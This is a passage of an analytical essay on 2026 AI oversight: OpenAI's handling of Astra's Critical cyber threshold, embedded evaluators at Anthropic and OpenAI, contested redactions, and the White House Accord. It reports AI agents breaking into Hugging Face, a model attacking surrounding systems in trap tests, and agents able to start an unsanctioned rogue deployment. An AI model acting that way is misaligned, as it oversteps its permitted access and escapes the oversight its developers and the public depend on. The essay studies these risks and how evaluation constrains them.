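OpenAI faced a similar decision that August over Astra and its threshold for Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Under its framework, a model at that level requires safeguards even during development, so the decision had larger consequences. OpenAI did pause some of its work, but not all of it because of the threshold. Its own statements give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
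|---|---|
| After the break-in at Hugging Face in July | Paused some uses of its models in research, and paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many smaller pieces of work |
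| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI attributes the pause to the break-in, so it shouldn't be credited to the framework. The threshold led more directly to stricter security for all work with Astra and to monitoring whenever the model used tools.

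The hold on the large run is harder to attribute to one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI doesn't give the hold's start date, but it lasted longer than the two-week pause. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold probably delayed those more than the model OpenAI released in September.

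OpenAI writes that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't say how much money they cost. It released Astra 27 days after the first warning but doesn't say when it had originally meant to, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. The only figure it gives for the resources used is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models and continues after the pauses end.

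OpenAI's threshold was easier to judge than Anthropic's because it didn't require estimating how fast the world would be moving without AI. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. It also worked out how to turn an ordinary user's access to a secure operating system into full control. People can still argue about what counts as "many" well-protected systems.

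OpenAI also handled its uncertainty better. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and it published that conclusion the next day. Anthropic published its second Risk Report a week later, but included its own judgement of "plausible" only in the private version.

OpenAI published weaker evidence for its judgement that Astra was safe enough to release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also set traps based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did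 not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

OpenAI's framework requires a complete halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, but OpenAI never carried out such a halt. In August, it continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls while other work waited. This may well have satisfied the framework, since OpenAI had only said that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and specifying safeguards takes less time than installing them. When OpenAI finally concluded that Astra was Critical, it said in the same statement that the safeguards were good enough, so it never officially had a Critical model without adequate protection.

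## Autumn 2026: outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders learned how unsure Anthropic was about its "not yet" only because METR had read the private version of the company's August Risk Report. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. An embedded evaluator is an assessor with access close to an employee's, though companies also use the term for people with much less access.

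Embedded evaluators can watch a developer make choices it otherwise makes alone. If a company publishes only its most reassuring results, an evaluator with access to its files can find the others. An evaluator who sees how the company's own engineers run a model can also tell whether the safety testers gave it a worse harness. But the developer still sets the threshold and decides whether to release the model. So far it has also decided which evaluators to let in and what they can see, and has usually had some say over what they publish.

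### METR's agreements with the companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR had previously had to submit some of its evaluation reports to companies for approval, but the four companies had no right to approve the public report.

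METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It didn't think they could have made one very hard to stop. All four companies deserve credit for letting METR use their information, since no company would welcome this finding about its own systems.

However, each company could leave without any announcement until it had approved the use of its information. Such departures can make an industry look safer than it is. If four companies in ten would come out badly, and two of those four leave, only two of the remaining eight look bad. Readers, unaware that any had left, would think the problem affected 25% of companies instead of 40%.

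METR also acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, such as how hard to push back on redactions. It mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. One reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", which seems fair.

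The companies have less financial influence over METR. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement, and its *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August. This avoids the most obvious fault of the audit system in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. But companies have given METR access to their models and tokens to run them, and much of its work would be impossible without that access.

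The Mythos 5.1 evaluation also shows that a company can have a lot of control over an evaluation without paying the evaluator. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and let it test the model for ten business days. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). The summary still has some value because METR could have refused to approve it, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

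Anthropic had allowed closer scrutiny of its redactions in March, when it gave METR the full version of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria. Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but they had an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic had good reasons for removing them.

On 20 October, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's work, the section of the August Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. This is reassuring about that review, but Anthropic might have vetoed a harsher one, and a reviewer who knows this may write more gently.

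### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions.

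Anthropic said that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to know nearly as much as the company does and to tell the public what they conclude. One of the standards it set for independence is that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The daily work is similar, but bank examiners represent a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR, whose main power is to publish.

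Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. It has held early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said access isn't enough, because evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

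### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what the public gains when outside evaluators get deep access. METR spent 11 weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). The main finding was that Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled.

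METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It disclosed both at the top of the assessment and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing it. Disclosing redactions this way is much better than leaving them unmentioned, because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

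Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This justification is stronger than it would be in most industries, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace might help others do the same, and faster AI research is the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't judge how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival.

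METR regretted that readers would have to rely on its judgement. This reliance matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to combine it. Another competent group might have reached a noticeably different number from the same material.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the report or the missing information. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard to verify, but called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

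Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something isn't a good reason to refuse to show it privately to a parliamentary committee. That is right, but every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and most politicians would need help to interpret the evidence. A second technical group could read the full report and tell the public whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, would be an obvious candidate. Such a review would check METR's work in roughly the way the back-checks in Gujarat checked the auditors' work.

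### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilot

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar promise, and the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed the public. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo Research would send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or the systems meant to control them.
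- METR would look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It could set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access it had agreed with OpenAI.
- Transluce would spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own alignment tests, to see how well they catch behavior such as deception and cheating.
- Goodfire would study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, and would also publish some of its findings.

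OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed a scope with each. Depending on the project, the assessors can see material such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI is also giving Apollo the tools and computing power for its tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which can be useful but isn't much of a check on the company.

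The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. It can also ask Apollo Research to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unflattering. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

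A further rule bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it, such as that a safety test was badly run, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also means that an employee's warning may reach the public only as a statement that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

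| Engagement in 2026 | Scope and access | The company's power over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies, May | AI agents used inside the companies; their best internal models, with raw reasoning | No veto; each company could redact its own non-public facts or leave silently |
| METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ability to do AI research; company data and ten business days with the model | Anthropic could edit the summary, which METR then signed off |
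| METR's review for Anthropic, October | The misalignment section of one Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's team at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like access for six people | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research; 11 weeks of deep access | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could say that it had |
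| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | A scope agreed with each assessor; access depends on the project | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Critics complained that this was far less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees might discuss problems that nobody thought to mention to the assessors.

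OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's explanation is a good reason to start with a pilot but a poor excuse for falling short of the pledge, since there were no standards in September either. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and read no internal messages would find it hard to do the job. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments to the White House and didn't mention the pledge. The pilot is only a first phase, so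 OpenAI could still keep the pledge by expanding access later.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about the scope of the work. Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and Nightingale researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

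Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement, but the difference matters because one of the claims Apollo is supposed to assess is that training did not encourage models to undermine control. If training has ten stages and one of them does encourage this, an assessor who sees a single stage at random has a 10% chance of seeing the right one. If the developer picks the stage, the chance could be lower. The dispute shows the value of Apollo's right to describe its own limits, because the public heard about the problem within three weeks of the announcement rather than after the four months were over.

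### The White House Accord

The commitments that OpenAI cited come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign the accord. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to have an independent board committee review reports on their progress.

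The Accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company must do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, hire an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards, and try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

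These dates are an improvement on the vague commitments of 2023. People can easily check whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be much harder to check whether the auditor is doing anything useful. The audit itself has no completion date, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

The Accord also does not define an adequate audit. Its requirements for outside assessment are broad, the companies hire the auditors, and the companies themselves set the minimum standards due in January. OpenAI already counts its pilot with embedded evaluators toward its commitments, including an Apollo assessment whose scope OpenAI and Apollo dispute.

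Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, which could matter to companies that want government contracts. The FTC might still treat a broken public promise as deception. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters the Accord was "a start". The administration has not said what would come next, and Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

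### Auditing without a standard

Even a well-paid, independent auditor with full access needs standards to audit against. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules that existed before the company made its sales. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has comparable rules for the risk of losing control of AI, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

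Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Most of the companies' safety claims are also too vague to prove or disprove. An auditor who approved such a claim would lend it authority without adding much evidence.

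Cotra wants outside evaluators to work like scientists, investigating the important questions and publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safeguards that work, and scientists who have no stake in faster AI development could help decide the standards. The evidence could also help people judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, it is hard to tell whether they were thorough or just friendly to the company, and companies have an incentive to hire friendly evaluators.

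METR's own work shows how much companies' openness depends on the subject. Cotra, who works there, thinks a careful reader of METR's August report on the Hugging Face break-in could interpret the evidence about as well as Cotra could. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic with most of the best evidence missing. Companies may tolerate openness about an accident that is already public, but they are much less likely to tolerate it about the methods that keep them ahead of competitors.

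Cotra is probably right about the biggest questions, but an auditor can usefully check smaller ones now. Without a theory of AI risk, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a blank survey answer as a negative one, and that its private report was less certain than its public one. An evaluator inside a company could also check whether staff ran the tests they had planned, with the effort they had promised. This would be easier if companies preregistered their tests, which would give the evaluator a dated plan to compare with what staff did. Judging whether the plan was good would still require the science that Cotra wants.

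### Developers that ask for laws

Every arrangement described so far depends on the company's consent, and a company that regrets letting evaluators in can decline to renew the agreement. Some developers have asked governments to make parts of these arrangements compulsory. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a more ambitious plan in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

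Amodei wants laws that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. Under these laws, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. White describes the wait as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and says it is meant to keep humans involved. Amodei opposes a general pause.

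A company that wouldn't adopt such a limit alone still has a good reason to want it in law. Suppose Anthropic is six weeks ahead of a rival. Waiting 90 days alone would put it almost seven weeks behind, but if both companies had to wait, it would keep its lead. This fits the argument Anthropic made in February when it dropped its promise to pause. White says Anthropic has begun taking voluntary steps toward Amodei's principles.

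David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies steer regulation for their own benefit, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The accusation has some basis, because Anthropic can pay for lawyers, security and evaluators more easily than a new company can, and a government with few experts of its own would probably ask the leading developers to help write the rules.

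But parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. The waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, which is often Anthropic, and slower rivals below the limit could use those months to catch up. Self-interest is a more serious worry in the details, such as who chooses the evaluators, who settles disputes over redactions, and who decides what counts as an adequate audit. If a law left those decisions to the developers, it would make outside evaluation compulsory but let them keep much of the control they have now.
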